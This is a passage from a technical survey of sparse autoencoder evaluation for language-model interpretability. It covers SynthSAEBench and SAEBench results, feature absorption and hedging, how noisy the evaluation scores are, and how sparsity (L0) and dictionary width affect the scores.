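Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five SAE designs at L0 values from 15 to 45, with five seeds each. Four of the designs have already appeared here. The fifth, Matching Pursuit, chooses its latents one at a time, subtracting each latent's contribution before choosing the next. Decode Research's *SynthSAEBench* page gives exact scores at two L0 values:

| Design | F1 at L0 20 | F1 at L0 25 | MCC at L0 20 | MCC at L0 25 | Variance explained at L0 25 |
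|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka (BatchTopK) | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| BatchTopK | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| JumpReLU | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| L1 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| Matching Pursuit | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.84 |

The standard deviation across seeds was below 0.005 for every F1 score, so the large gaps are not due to training noise. The Matryoshka SAE had the best F1 at both L0 values and the best MCC at an L0 of 25, despite reconstructing the data worse than every design except L1. BatchTopK and JumpReLU had almost identical results.

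BatchTopK and JumpReLU had much better F1 scores at an L0 of 20 than at 25, even though a typical vector contains about 25 of the 4,096 most common features, which would seem to make 25 the right L0 for an SAE of this width. Decode Research attributes this to absorption without explaining further. A likely reason is that an absorbing SAE needs fewer active latents for the same input, so training it to an L0 of 25 adds false alarms. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that a higher L0 generally increased recall and lowered precision.

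Matching Pursuit had the best reconstruction and the worst F1. To find out why, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536. With fewer dimensions, the same features overlap more. As overlap increased, the other designs explained less of the variance, but Matching Pursuit explained more while its F1 and MCC fell. It apparently used accidental overlap between features to improve its reconstruction. Ranking the designs by reconstruction error would therefore have been misleading.

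*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports a similar gap on a different synthetic dataset. Three of the four designs it tested recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features while explaining about 71% of the variance. The recovery percentages aren't comparable with an MCC, which gives partial credit for a direction that is nearly right.

None of the SAE designs came close to a supervised probe. Logistic regression trained on the synthetic activations detected the 4,096 most common features with an average F1 of 0.974, compared with 0.88 for the best SAE. The activations therefore contained information that the SAEs failed to separate.

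### No separate score for absorption or hedging

SynthSAEBench doesn't score absorption or hedging separately. Both lower the MCC, and absorption also lowers recall, but other faults can lower these scores too. The benchmark's other metrics cover reconstruction, L0, dead latents and shrinkage. Chanin later used it to audit SAEBench's general quality metrics, but left absorption out of that audit.

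One could still use the data to score absorption and hedging separately. For absorption, one could compare a parent latent's recall on inputs with and without a particular child feature. In the toy model, recall is 1 without the child and 0 with it. For hedging, one could measure how much each decoder column includes features that have no latent of their own. Random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.04, so a useful score would need to subtract that baseline.

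In the comments on *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*, one of the benchmark's creators estimates hedging indirectly. To rule out encoder errors, he gave a decoder with 4,096 columns the true feature activations and trained only the decoder. Its MCC was about 0.87. A decoder made of the true directions would have an MCC of 1, so training to minimise reconstruction error evidently moved the columns away from those directions. The Matryoshka SAE's MCC of 0.79 is therefore closer to the practical limit at this width than it looks.

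The post describes an AI agent that modified the Matryoshka design until the SAE's F1 reached 0.97, while its MCC rose only to 0.84. As in the toy example, latents can fire at almost exactly the right times while their directions still mix features. Such an SAE may be good enough for detecting features, but adding one of its decoder columns to a model's activations would also add parts of other features.

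### How realistic the synthetic features are

The main objection to SynthSAEBench is that a language model's features may be quite different from its synthetic ones. Some concepts may not correspond to a single direction. Days of the week, for example, might lie on a circle, and other concepts might form a continuous surface. Real features can also have several parents. "Short" is a child of "starts with S", "adjective" and "ends with T", whereas a feature in SynthSAEBench-16k has at most one parent.

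Chanin and Garriga-Alonso accept that the features are simplified, and that nobody knows the right number of features or the right amount of correlation, hierarchy and overlap. They argue that the benchmark is still a best case, because SAEs are built on the assumption that features are linear directions. A design that fails when this is true by construction is very unlikely to work on a real model. They also point out that the benchmark reproduces several results from language models, including the Matryoshka SAE's good latents and poor reconstruction, the gap between SAEs and supervised probes, and the nearly equal performance of BatchTopK and JumpReLU.

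The first answer holds for linearity, but the benchmark isn't a best case in every respect. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that its features overlap about as much as a billion features would in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B, and larger models would have less overlap. A design could fail on the benchmark because of this overlap and still do well on a real model. The results also show that SAEs have problems even when features are linear, but nonlinear features could cause further problems in a language model. The paper therefore goes too far in concluding that the bottleneck is in SAE designs and training, not in the assumption of linear features.

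The agreement with language-model results is better evidence, but it isn't fully independent, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso deliberately included the hierarchy and correlation that earlier work had found difficult for SAEs. They also varied the settings to see whether the ranking changed. When they deepened the trees to six levels below the root, the Matryoshka SAE still had the best F1 and MCC. Stronger correlations slightly lowered F1 and, for most designs, improved reconstruction, as expected from hedging. But when they made each feature's magnitude vary much more, the L1 SAE, which has the worst MCC in the standard version, had the best. They don't know why, or how much magnitudes vary in a real model.

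Improvements on the benchmark don't necessarily carry over to language models either. One of the agent's changes was an encoder that estimates the activations, then corrects the estimate once using the remaining error. It improved the scores on SynthSAEBench-16k, but at the same correction strength it seemed to break SAEs trained on language models. When the correction was weaker, the post's author couldn't distinguish any benefit from noise in the SAEBench results.

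## Setting up a fair comparison and telling a real difference from noise

If a change to an SAE's design makes no visible difference on SAEBench, either the change does little or the comparison was too weak to detect its effect. To tell which, researchers need SAEs that differ only in the design being tested, and an estimate of how much the scores vary for other reasons. The procedure is roughly this:

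1. Fix the language model, the layer and the training text, and train every SAE on the same tokens in the same order.
2. For each design and width, train SAEs at several L0 values.
3. Measure each SAE's actual L0 and its number of live latents.
4. Run the same version of the absorption test on all of them, with the same settings, and keep the results for each letter.
5. Plot the scores against measured L0 and compare the curves at the same L0.
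6. Repeat the training with new random seeds, and compare the gap between designs with the variation between runs.

### The SAEBench training suite

Karvonen and colleagues trained seven SAE designs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 8 of Pythia-160M, at widths of 4k, 16k and 65k and six target L0 values from 20 to 640. That makes $7 \times 3 \times 6 \times 2 = 252$ combinations. They describe the suite as "over 200" SAEs, so it probably has only one training run per combination and leaves out the sixth step.

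Each SAE was trained on the same 500 million tokens of the Pile in the same order, in batches of 2,048, with a learning rate of $3 \times 10^{-4}$. Before training, the activations were rescaled to a mean squared length of 1, which makes it easier to use the same settings on different models and layers. Each decoder started as the transpose of its encoder because this was found to help prevent dead latents.

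In the beta version of SAEBench, from December 2024, ReLU SAEs had less absorption than the newer designs. After Karvonen and colleagues improved the ReLU training, they had the most absorption of any design. Karvonen and colleagues believe the earlier ReLU SAEs scored well because so many of their latents were dead. This makes sense, since a latent that never fires can't absorb anything. A low absorption score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the number of live latents.

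The beta also defined absorption differently, requiring an absorbing latent to have a cosine similarity of at least 0.025 with the probe and to supply at least 40% of the projection. Neuronpedia, the website that hosts the results, still lists the beta scores as a separate release ("Dec 24") next to the current one ("Jan 25"), and a comparison shouldn't mix the two.

### Comparing at the same L0

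Absorption depends so strongly on L0 that comparing two individual SAEs can be meaningless. When Dvořák ran the first-letter test on Gemma Scope SAEs of the same design, all with 16k latents and at layer 12, the absorption rate fell from 0.127 at an L0 of 22 to 0.010 at an L0 of 445.

TopK SAEs hit their target L0 exactly, but penalty-trained SAEs can miss theirs, and the L0 of BatchTopK SAEs can drift slightly on new text. A fair comparison therefore uses the L0 measured on the same text for every design. SAEBench measures L0 on web text in sequences of 128 tokens, whereas training used the Pile with 1,024 tokens of context. L0 may differ again on the spelling prompts.

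Here is an invented case in which a JumpReLU SAE misses its target:

| Design | Target L0 | Measured L0 | Absorption score |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 80 | 80 | 0.20 |
| JumpReLU | 80 | 62 | 0.27 |
| JumpReLU | 160 | 118 | 0.17 |

Going by the targets, TopK has the lower absorption score by 0.07. But the JumpReLU SAE is sparser than intended, and sparser SAEs absorb more. To estimate what a JumpReLU SAE would score at an L0 of 80, one can interpolate between the two measured points. A logarithmic scale for L0 is a natural choice, since each target is double the last:

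$$w = \frac{\ln(80/62)}{\ln(118/62)} \approx 0.40, \qquad 0.27 - 0.40 \times (0.27 - 0.17) = 0.23$$

The gap at equal L0 is 0.03, so more than half of the apparent difference came from the missed target. Interpolating on a linear scale would give 0.24 instead of 0.23, so a difference of about 0.01 between designs isn't worth reporting.

Interpolation works only between measured points. If the sparsest JumpReLU SAE has an L0 of 62, there is no good way to estimate JumpReLU's score at an L0 of 20 without training another SAE with a higher sparsity penalty.

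Averaging over a range of L0 values doesn't remove the problem. Suppose two designs have the same curve, scoring 0.30 at an L0 of 40 and 0.10 less each time L0 doubles. If the first design's SAEs have L0 values of 40, 80 and 160, their average score is 0.20. If the second design's SAEs have L0 values of 55, 110 and 190, their average is 0.16. Karvonen and colleagues average over L0 values from 40 to 200 in their main plot of the effects of width, and for this reason they warn readers not to use it to compare designs.

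One recommendation is to train several SAEs with L0 values between 20 and 200, along with baselines trained in the same way. Each L0 value requires a separate training run, so with six values, a design that does better at all six is more convincing than one that does better at only one. If two designs were equally good and the six comparisons were independent, a given design would do better in all six with probability 1/64. The comparisons probably aren't fully independent, though, because the SAEs share their training data and may share a random seed.

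### Equal tokens or equal compute

All the SAEs in the suite trained on the same number of tokens, but training compute grows in proportion to an SAE's width, so a 65k SAE used about 16 times as much as a 4k one. With the same compute as the 65k SAE, the 4k SAE could have trained on 8 billion tokens.

Training every SAE on the same number of tokens is a reasonable way to compare designs at one width, where they need similar compute. It is less clearly fair for comparing widths, because a wide SAE may need more tokens to finish learning. Karvonen and colleagues found that many scores had made most of their gains by 50 million tokens, but they tested this on SAEs with 16k latents and suggest that wider ones may benefit from longer training.

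Karvonen and colleagues note that absorption increases with training time. If the 65k SAEs were less fully trained than the 4k ones, their absorption scores would probably have kept rising with more training, and a comparison at equal tokens would then understate the effect of width on absorption.

Reconstruction error is an unreliable sign of whether training has finished. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* describes runs with limited compute in which reconstruction seemed to have converged, but decoder columns from different seeds were hardly more similar than expected by chance.

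The same problem is worse with public SAEs. Gemma Scope's SAEs were trained for much longer than SAEBench's, on different text and with a different context length, and Karvonen and colleagues say that comparing the two is not "apples to apples". Dvořák measured absorption rates for Gemma Scope that were about a third of SAEBench's rates for JumpReLU SAEs. He attributes this to better training, but longer training should have increased absorption. The two sets differ in too many ways for us to tell what caused the gap.

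### The layer and the language model

A result from one layer may not hold at another. Karvonen and colleagues found that in Gemma-2-2B, wider dictionaries were strictly worse at sparse probing in early layers but had mixed results in later ones. They recommend testing several layers, although their own comparison of designs uses one layer per model.

The choice of language model also affects the results. Trends in reconstruction were similar in Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M, but trends in absorption and the other scores that depend on labelled concepts differed substantially. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that Pythia-160M represents concepts such as spelling and professions too weakly, and base their main conclusions on Gemma-2-2B.

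This is plausible for absorption. If a model barely represents first letters, its probe directions will be poor references and the probes will classify fewer tokens correctly, so the average will cover a smaller and perhaps easier set of tokens. Dvořák's experiment is at most weak evidence against this explanation. His projection rate hardly changed when he made Gemma worse at the spelling task, but he did this by changing the prompt, which affects the model's answers more than how it represents letters.

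Pythia-160M's residual stream also has only 768 dimensions, compared with Gemma-2-2B's 2,304, which affects the comparison in two ways. Two random directions have a typical cosine similarity of about 0.036 in Pythia-160M and 0.02 in Gemma-2-2B, so unrelated latents would add more to Pythia-160M's absorption score under SAEBench's listed settings. And a 65k SAE has about 85 latents per dimension in Pythia-160M but only 28 in Gemma-2-2B, so dictionaries of the same width aren't equally large relative to the residual stream.

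Anyone who uses a small model to save compute should report the probes' accuracy and be cautious about applying the resulting ranking of designs to larger models.

### How long the absorption test takes

On an RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card, the absorption test takes 33 minutes to set up and then 26 minutes for each SAE with 16k latents on Gemma-2-2B. Only one of the other SAEBench tests is slower. Comparing two designs at six L0 values would take $33 + 12 \times 26 = 345$ minutes, or just under six hours. If each SAE were trained three times, testing them all would take about 16 hours.

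Training takes much more compute. Chanin needed about three hours on an H100, a far more powerful card, to train an SAE with 32k latents on 300 million tokens. At that speed, training 36 SAEs on 500 million tokens each would take around 180 hours. This is probably why so few comparisons repeat their training runs.

A useful step before testing new SAEs is to run the tests on a public one and check that the results match the published scores. Chanin did this for a Gemma Scope SAE. Eight of the nine scores he compared were within 0.012 of the published values, and the other was off by 0.042.

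### The May 2026 audit

The most thorough study of noise in SAEBench is Chanin's audit from May 2026. It covers six of the evaluations: the original sparse probing test, the newer version with 113 datasets (sae-probes), automated interpretability, RAVEL, and two tests of concept removal (SCR and TPP). In automated interpretability, one language model describes a latent and another uses the description to predict when the latent fires. RAVEL tests whether changing one fact about something, such as the country Paris is in, leaves other facts about it unchanged.

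Chanin left out the absorption test, as a diagnostic for a single failure, so his results don't establish how noisy absorption scores are.

The audit consists of three tests:

- **Reseeding.** He ran each evaluation five times on the same SAE with different random seeds. Any variation in the scores must come from the evaluation.
- **Training.** He scored SAEs repeatedly during training, to see whether the scores improved and whether they could tell different SAEs apart.
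- **Known features.** He trained 35 SAEs on the synthetic data of SynthSAEBench-16k, and checked whether a better score went with a better match to the true features.

### SCR and TPP

Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR) starts with a classifier that has learned the wrong thing. For example, Karvonen and colleagues train one to tell professors from nurses using only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so it can rely on gender. They then find the $N$ latents most closely related to gender, set them to zero, and test the classifier on biographies with all four combinations. The score is the share of the possible improvement that this achieves:

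$$\text{SCR} = \frac{A_{\text{ablated}} - A_{\text{biased}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{biased}}}$$

Each $A$ is an accuracy, and $A_{\text{oracle}}$ is the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on professions. If removing the latents raises accuracy from 0.60 to 0.74, and the oracle's accuracy is 0.95, the score is $0.14/0.35 = 0.40$.

Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP) uses one probe for each of several classes, such as different professions. It removes the $N$ latents that matter most to one class's probe, then subtracts the other probes' average drop in accuracy from that probe's drop. If the "dentist" probe's accuracy drops by 0.35 and the others' by 0.05 on average, the dentist class contributes 0.30 to the score.

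Both scores should be high if an SAE keeps each concept in a few latents of its own. Splitting and absorption could lower them, because both leave parts of a concept in latents that the test might not remove.

### The smallest reliable difference

These are the results of reseeding on a Gemma Scope SAE with 65k latents at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B:

| Evaluation | Mean score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
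|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, $k = 1$ | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| sae-probes, $k = 5$ | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| RAVEL, disentangle | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL, cause | 0.676 | 0.019 | 0.075 |
| Sparse probing, $k = 1$ | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| Sparse probing, $k = 5$ | 0.852 | 0.003 | 0.012 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| SCR, $N = 10$ | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
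| SCR, $N = 500$ | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| TPP, $N = 50$ | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |
| TPP, $N = 500$ | 0.345 | 0.010 | 0.039 |

The last column is for someone who scores two SAEs once each and wants to know whether the gap is larger than noise would produce. If one score has a standard deviation of $s$, the difference between two has a standard deviation of $s\sqrt{2}$. Because Chanin estimates $s$ from only five runs, he uses a $t$-distribution with four degrees of freedom, whose 95% limit is 2.776. The smallest reliable difference is then

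$$2.776 \times \sqrt{2} \times s \approx 3.93\,s$$

For SCR with $N = 10$, the smallest reliable difference is $3.93 \times 0.008 \approx 0.031$. If one SAE scores 0.174 and another scores 0.194, the gap is only 0.020, so it could easily be noise. For TPP with $N = 50$, the smallest reliable difference is almost as large as the average score.

Averaging over several seeds makes smaller differences reliable. Chanin's formula for $S$ seeds per SAE is

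$$t_{0.025,\,2S-2} \times s\sqrt{2/S}$$

which gives about $2.3\,s$ for three seeds and $1.5\,s$ for five. He prints 1.6 and 1.0, which don't follow from the formula and would make some unreliable differences look reliable.

These thresholds are approximate for two other reasons. First, the noise can vary widely between SAEs. For SCR with $N = 500$, the standard deviation ranged from 0.007 to 0.060 across the four public SAEs Chanin tested, which came from three families of language models. Second, each threshold applies to only one comparison at a time. Seven designs make 21 pairs, so even if all seven were equally good, on average about one pair would pass a 95% threshold by chance.

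### Telling similar SAEs apart

Rerunning an evaluation with different seeds shows how precisely it measures one SAE, but a claim about a design also has to account for variation between training runs. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs with 131k latents on Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed. Only 30% of the features were shared between seeds. According to *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (2026), their work also suggests that TopK SAEs depend more on the seed than ReLU SAEs.

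Chanin's second test includes this kind of variation. He trained four variants of the Matryoshka SAE, each with three different seeds, and scored them at regular intervals. The variants differed only in how many nested group sizes they used at each training step, from one to four. He then divided the variance of each score among the variant, the training seed and changes between checkpoints. If a score were pure noise, the variant's share would have less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of exceeding 20%.

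Only seven of the 34 scores passed that mark. Four were basic measures: mean squared error, explained variance, the cosine similarity between input and reconstruction, and the share of live latents. The other three were sae-probes with $k = 1$, sae-probes with $k = 5$, and one of RAVEL's three scores. For the original sparse probing test with $k = 1$, the variant accounted for 5% of the variance and the training seed for 71%.

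This doesn't prove that the other 27 scores are bad. The variants differed reliably in reconstruction, but they may have been almost equally good at separating concepts, in which case even a good score wouldn't distinguish them. Chanin also reports that nine scores ranked a different variant first with each of the three seeds, but acknowledges that this count isn't evidence in itself. If the top variant were chosen at random each time, this would happen for 38% of scores, or about 13 of the 34.

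When Chanin compared two SAE designs at two L0 values, the rankings from different scores agreed moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.44. Among the Matryoshka variants, which differed less from each other, the average correlation was only 0.08. SAEBench can probably detect a large difference between designs from single runs, but not the effect of a small adjustment.

Scores also depend on how the evaluation is set up. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* found that choices of evaluation method together caused more variation in automated interpretability scores on two language models than the SAE's architecture did. Absorption scores also depend heavily on evaluation settings.

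### What the failure of SCR and TPP affects

SCR and TPP did badly on all three tests, and Chanin recommends that nobody use them to evaluate SAEs.

In the longer experiment, TPP with $N = 50$ or more fell during training for all four SAEs, as if they were getting worse. On the synthetic data, TPP with $N = 10$ was almost uncorrelated ($-0.03$) with how well the SAEs matched the true features.

SCR's results were more mixed. With $N = 10$, its scores had a correlation of 0.65 with the true match, about as good as some versions of sparse probing. But an SAE built from the true features, which should have scored highest, scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained ones. With $N = 500$, the correlation was $-0.64$, so better SAEs tended to get worse scores. When Chanin changed the synthetic data, the correlation for $N = 10$ ranged from $-0.10$ to 0.90, though these figures come from only five SAEs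 per dataset.

These failures weaken some of SAEBench's main conclusions. Karvonen and colleagues found that the Matryoshka SAE did best on five of eight metrics, including SCR and TPP. Without those two, it did best on three of six: absorption, RAVEL and sparse probing. The claim that most designs get worse at separating concepts as they widen also relies partly on SCR.

The effect on the SCR results may be limited, because Karvonen and colleagues mainly used $N = 20$, where SCR still correlated positively with the true match on the standard synthetic data. But the evidence for SCR and TPP is now too weak to support a conclusion that the other metrics don't also support.

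### Estimating the noise in absorption scores

No later audit seems to have measured the noise in absorption scores. Dvořák's study comes closest, with a random-direction baseline and confidence intervals. The intervals account for the limited number of tokens he tested, but not for variation from a new evaluation seed or a newly trained SAE. Researchers who want to report a difference in absorption will have to estimate the noise themselves, and there are three kinds of variation to consider.

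The first source of noise is variation between evaluation seeds on the same SAE. Each new seed should change how the vocabulary is split into training and test tokens, and each run should retrain the probes and identify the main latents again. Reusing saved probes would hide part of the noise. On Karvonen and colleagues' hardware, five full repeats would take about five hours for one SAE.

Absorption scores may jump between these repeats. In the earlier example, the latent for S-words in capitals fell just short of becoming a main latent. A slightly different set of tokens could push it over the threshold and halve the letter's absorption score. Recording the number of main latents in each repeat would show whether this had happened.

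The second is variation between training runs, which matters most for a claim about a design. Suppose three runs of one design have absorption scores of 0.18, 0.20 and 0.22, and three runs of another have 0.11, 0.14 and 0.17, all at the same L0. The averages are 0.20 and 0.14. The pooled standard deviation is about 0.025, so the smallest reliable difference is

$$2.776 \times 0.0255 \times \sqrt{2/3} \approx 0.058$$

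The gap of 0.06 only just passes, even though the second design has 30% less absorption. With one run of each design, we couldn't tell whether the gap was real or noise. These numbers are invented, and the real variation could be smaller or larger.

Starting all the SAEs from the same random weights can make a comparison more sensitive, but it makes the results look more stable than they are. *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* started its six SAEs from the same weights, so it treats the instability it found as a lower bound.

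The third is variation between letters. Subtracting one design's score from the other's for each letter is better than comparing only the averages, because some letters have much more absorption than others. In the public results for a layer-0 Matryoshka SAE, the letter O had an absorption fraction of 0.84. If another SAE had 0.10 for O and the same scores for every other letter, its average would be lower by $0.74/26 \approx 0.028$, which is nearly the whole gap left in the JumpReLU example after matching L0. A difference that disappears when one letter is left out is weak evidence that the designs differ.

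The spread across letters can't replace repeated training, because all 26 scores come from the same SAE and an unusual training run could affect many of them at once.

Running the absorption test on SAEs known to be bad would also help. Chanin did this for the six evaluations in his audit, using a Gemma Scope SAE whose decoder columns he had shuffled. It scored 0.857 on sparse probing, compared with 0.858 for the intact SAE, because sparse probing never uses the decoder. An SAE with random weights and the same L0 still scored 0.744.

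The absorption test uses the decoder, but its result for a random SAE would depend on the settings. With the values Karvonen and colleagues list, the absorption score should be close to 1, because small accidental overlaps would count as absorption and the main latents would contribute almost nothing. If absorbing latents needed a cosine similarity of at least 0.1, almost none would qualify in Gemma-2-2B, and the same useless SAE should score close to 0, which would look perfect.

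## How the scores change with sparsity and dictionary width

Changing an SAE's L0 can change its absorption rate more than tenfold, so the main trends are visible even without repeated training runs. Absorption increases as an SAE gets sparser or wider, while hedging decreases with width, which mostly matches the toy models' predictions. Adjusting sparsity or width to reduce one failure tends to make something else worse.

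### Absorption and splitting by L0

Chanin and colleagues ran the first-letter test on all the Gemma Scope SAEs with 16k and 65k latents for Gemma-2-2B's residual stream. Up to layer 17, where their absorption test stops working, the absorption rate rose as L0 fell. The number of main latents per letter also rose, so sparser SAEs had more splitting too.

In Dvořák's 2026 results for 16k SAEs at layer 12, the absorption rate fell from 0.127 at an L0 of 22 to 0.010 at an L0 of 445, a drop of about 44% on average for each doubling of L0. Last letters had more absorption than first letters at medium and high L0. This is one person's unreviewed work, but the SAEBench curve has the same shape, and Chanin and colleagues found the same trend across many layers, so the direction of the effect seems secure. The size of the effect is less certain, since Dvořák's rates were well below SAEBench's.

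Absorption also varies by layer. Chanin and colleagues saw no obvious pattern between layers 0 and 17. As a baseline for a study of removing weights from language models, Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (*When Pruning Meets Interpretability*, 2026) ran SAEBench's version of the test on public SAEs at every layer of the same model. The mean absorption fraction was about 0.067 in both layers 0–8 and layers 9–17, but 0.121 in layers 18–25. The two measures agree where they overlap, and absorption may be worse in the late layers, which the 2024 test can't measure. However, the L0 of these SAEs may also vary between layers, so depth isn't necessarily the cause.

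In those late layers, the full absorption rate was 0.137, higher than the mean fraction. That shouldn't happen with the settings in SAEBench's paper. The public results for Matryoshka SAEs have the same pattern, so this is further evidence that the code uses stricter settings than the paper lists.

### Precision and recall by L0

For each letter, Chanin and colleagues also tested how well a single latent, the one whose encoder direction was closest to the probe direction, detected tokens starting with that letter. In SAEs with a low L0, these latents tended to have high precision and low recall, meaning they fired mostly on tokens that started with the letter but missed many others that did. In SAEs with a high L0, the latents fired on most of the tokens that started with the letter, but also on many that didn't.

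The average F1 was highest at an L0 of about 25–50 in layers 0–12 and about 50–100 in layers 13–25. No SAE matched the supervised probe at any L0. Chanin and colleagues warn against calling these ranges optimal, because the results also vary from letter to letter.

Here is an invented example of how a "starts with S" latent might change with L0. The vocabulary has 1,000 tokens that start with S and 9,000 that don't, and the probe classifies all of them correctly.

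| L0 | S-tokens it fires on | Other tokens it fires on | Precision | Recall | F1 | Highest possible absorption rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 600 | 30 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.40 |
| Medium | 800 | 120 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.20 |
| High | 950 | 900 | 0.51 | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.05 |

The last column gives the share of S-tokens on which the latent does not activate, which is an upper bound on the absorption the 2024 test could count. The real rate would be lower if some of these misses had other causes. For example, an SAE limited to a few active latents might leave the first letter out of its reconstruction.

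### Why raising L0 is not a cure

In the example, the limit on absorption falls steadily as L0 rises, but the latent with the least absorption is the worst detector of the three. Both absorption measures use only tokens that start with the letter, so false positives don't affect them. A latent that fired on every token in the vocabulary would have an absorption rate of 0, but if 10% of tokens started with S, its F1 for detecting S would be 0.18.

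Absorption also doesn't disappear at a high L0. It was still 1% in Dvořák's densest SAE. Chanin and colleagues concluded that changing an SAE's width or sparsity isn't enough to solve the problem.

A high L0 affects other uses of an SAE too. Karvonen and colleagues found that different SAEBench evaluations favour different values:

- **Lower L0** often makes latents easier for people to interpret.
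- **Medium L0** sometimes does best on sparse probing and spurious correlation removal (SCR).
- **Higher L0** improves reconstruction, reduces absorption, and raises the scores on RAVEL and targeted probe perturbation (TPP). Both of these did best at an L0 above 400.

They suggest an L0 of 50–150 as a reasonable compromise. Chanin's later audit found SCR and TPP unreliable, but a compromise is still needed without them because interpretability scores are best at a lower L0 than absorption and RAVEL scores. The exact range is a judgement about how to weigh the evaluations, so someone who cares mainly about one of them could reasonably choose a value outside it.

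### What happens when L0 is too low

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that L0 has a correct value, which in a toy model is the average number of features present in an input. Below that value, latents mix features together even when the SAE has a latent for every feature. Many papers instead treat L0 as a free choice, in which a sparser SAE gives up some accuracy for simpler explanations.

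Suppose two orthogonal features, $u$ and $v$, each occur alone on 10% of inputs and occur together on another 10%. The SAE has two latents and no biases, and only one latent can fire at a time.

| SAE | Direction of latent 1 | Direction of latent 2 | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | $u$ | $v$ | 0.10 |
| Lowest error | $u$ | $v + 0.62u$ | 0.038 |

The faithful SAE leaves out one whole feature whenever $u$ and $v$ are both present. The SAE with the lowest error uses its second latent for every input that contains $v$, with or without $u$, so the latent's direction lies between the best directions for those two cases. When only $v$ is present, this latent wrongly adds about 0.45 units of $u$.

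The first latent still has the correct direction, but it doesn't fire when both features are present. As a detector of $u$, it has perfect precision and a recall of 0.5, much like the latents in the sparsest Gemma Scope SAEs. This resembles absorption, although neither feature is a child of the other. It also resembles hedging, because the second latent adds part of a feature that may be absent. The distinction between absorption and hedging is therefore less clear when L0 is too low.

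Chanin and Garriga-Alonso demonstrated the mixing in a toy model with five features, two of them present on average. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five perfectly. They then lowered L0 to 1.8, which need not be a whole number because BatchTopK fixes only the average, and trained from the perfect solution. One feature was positively correlated with each of the other four, and the latents for those four all mixed in some of it. When the correlations were negative, the latents mixed in a negative amount instead.

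Training started from the correct dictionary, so the SAE can't simply have failed to find it. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that when L0 is below the true value, the correct dictionary isn't a local minimum of the expected squared error. Small changes towards a mixture lower the error, so training moves away from the correct dictionary.

A repeat of the experiment used 50 correlated features, of which 11 were present on average. At an L0 of 5, every latent mixed several features, and the latents for the most common features were especially bad. The trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE built from the true features and restricted to the same L0. Choosing between them by reconstruction error at equal sparsity would therefore favor the trained SAE over the one with the correct features.

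Starting training with too low an L0 can also leave an SAE with incorrect latents even after L0 is corrected. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs whose L0 moved gradually to the correct value of 11 over 25,000 steps, then stayed there for another 5,000. An SAE that started at an L0 of 20 learned the correct features, but one that started at 2 still had many incorrect latents at the end. SAEBench's penalty-trained SAEs should avoid this problem because Karvonen and colleagues raised the sparsity penalty gradually from zero, which brings L0 down from a high value.

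### What happens when L0 is too high

An L0 above the true value also causes latents to mix features, but this affected fewer latents in the toy model. At an L0 of 18, many latents were still correct, while others had learned arbitrary mixtures. The SAE has more active latents than it needs, so it can reconstruct the input in many ways, and the loss doesn't favour the one with a single latent for each feature.

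In this toy model, JumpReLU SAEs mostly avoided the wrong L0, staying close to 11 over a wide range of penalty coefficients. This helps anyone who wants the right L0, but it makes the penalty coefficient a poor guide to the SAE's sparsity.

### Looking for the right L0 in a language model

In a language model, nobody knows how many features are present. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose looking for signs of mixing in the decoder. If many latents contain parts of the same features, their decoder columns should be more similar to each other. They measure this with the average absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of latents:

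$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{2}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i<j}\lvert\cos(d_i, d_j)\rvert$$

Here $m$ is the dictionary width and $d_i$ is the decoder column of latent $i$. In the example with $u$ and $v$, $c_{\text{dec}}$ is 0 for the faithful SAE and 0.53 for the SAE with the lowest error. In the toy model with 50 features, $c_{\text{dec}}$ was lowest at the true L0 of 11.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32k latents on layer 5 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 7 of Llama-3.2-1B. In both models, $c_{\text{dec}}$ rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Performance on more than 100 sparse probing tasks peaked at about the same L0. They conclude that most SAEs in use are too sparse, since many public SAEs have an L0 below 100.

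An L0 of 200 is well above the 25–100 that gave the best first-letter detectors and slightly above SAEBench's compromise range. Part of the gap may come from the number of latents each test uses. The first-letter F1 scores use one latent per letter, whereas the sparse probing results that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B use 16 at once. A 16-latent probe can combine several partial detectors of a concept, so splitting and absorption should affect it less. Someone who wants one latent per concept might do better with a lower L0. The tests also cover different concepts, and first letters may not be typical.

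There may also be no single L0 that suits every latent. To look for mixing at layer 12, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso projected the model's activations onto the decoder columns. If a column mixes parts of many features, most inputs should have a sizeable projection onto it, positive or negative. Most projections were closer to zero at an L0 of 750 than at 200, which suggests less mixing, but a separate group of large projections also appeared. They suspect that 750 is too high for some latents and still too low for others.

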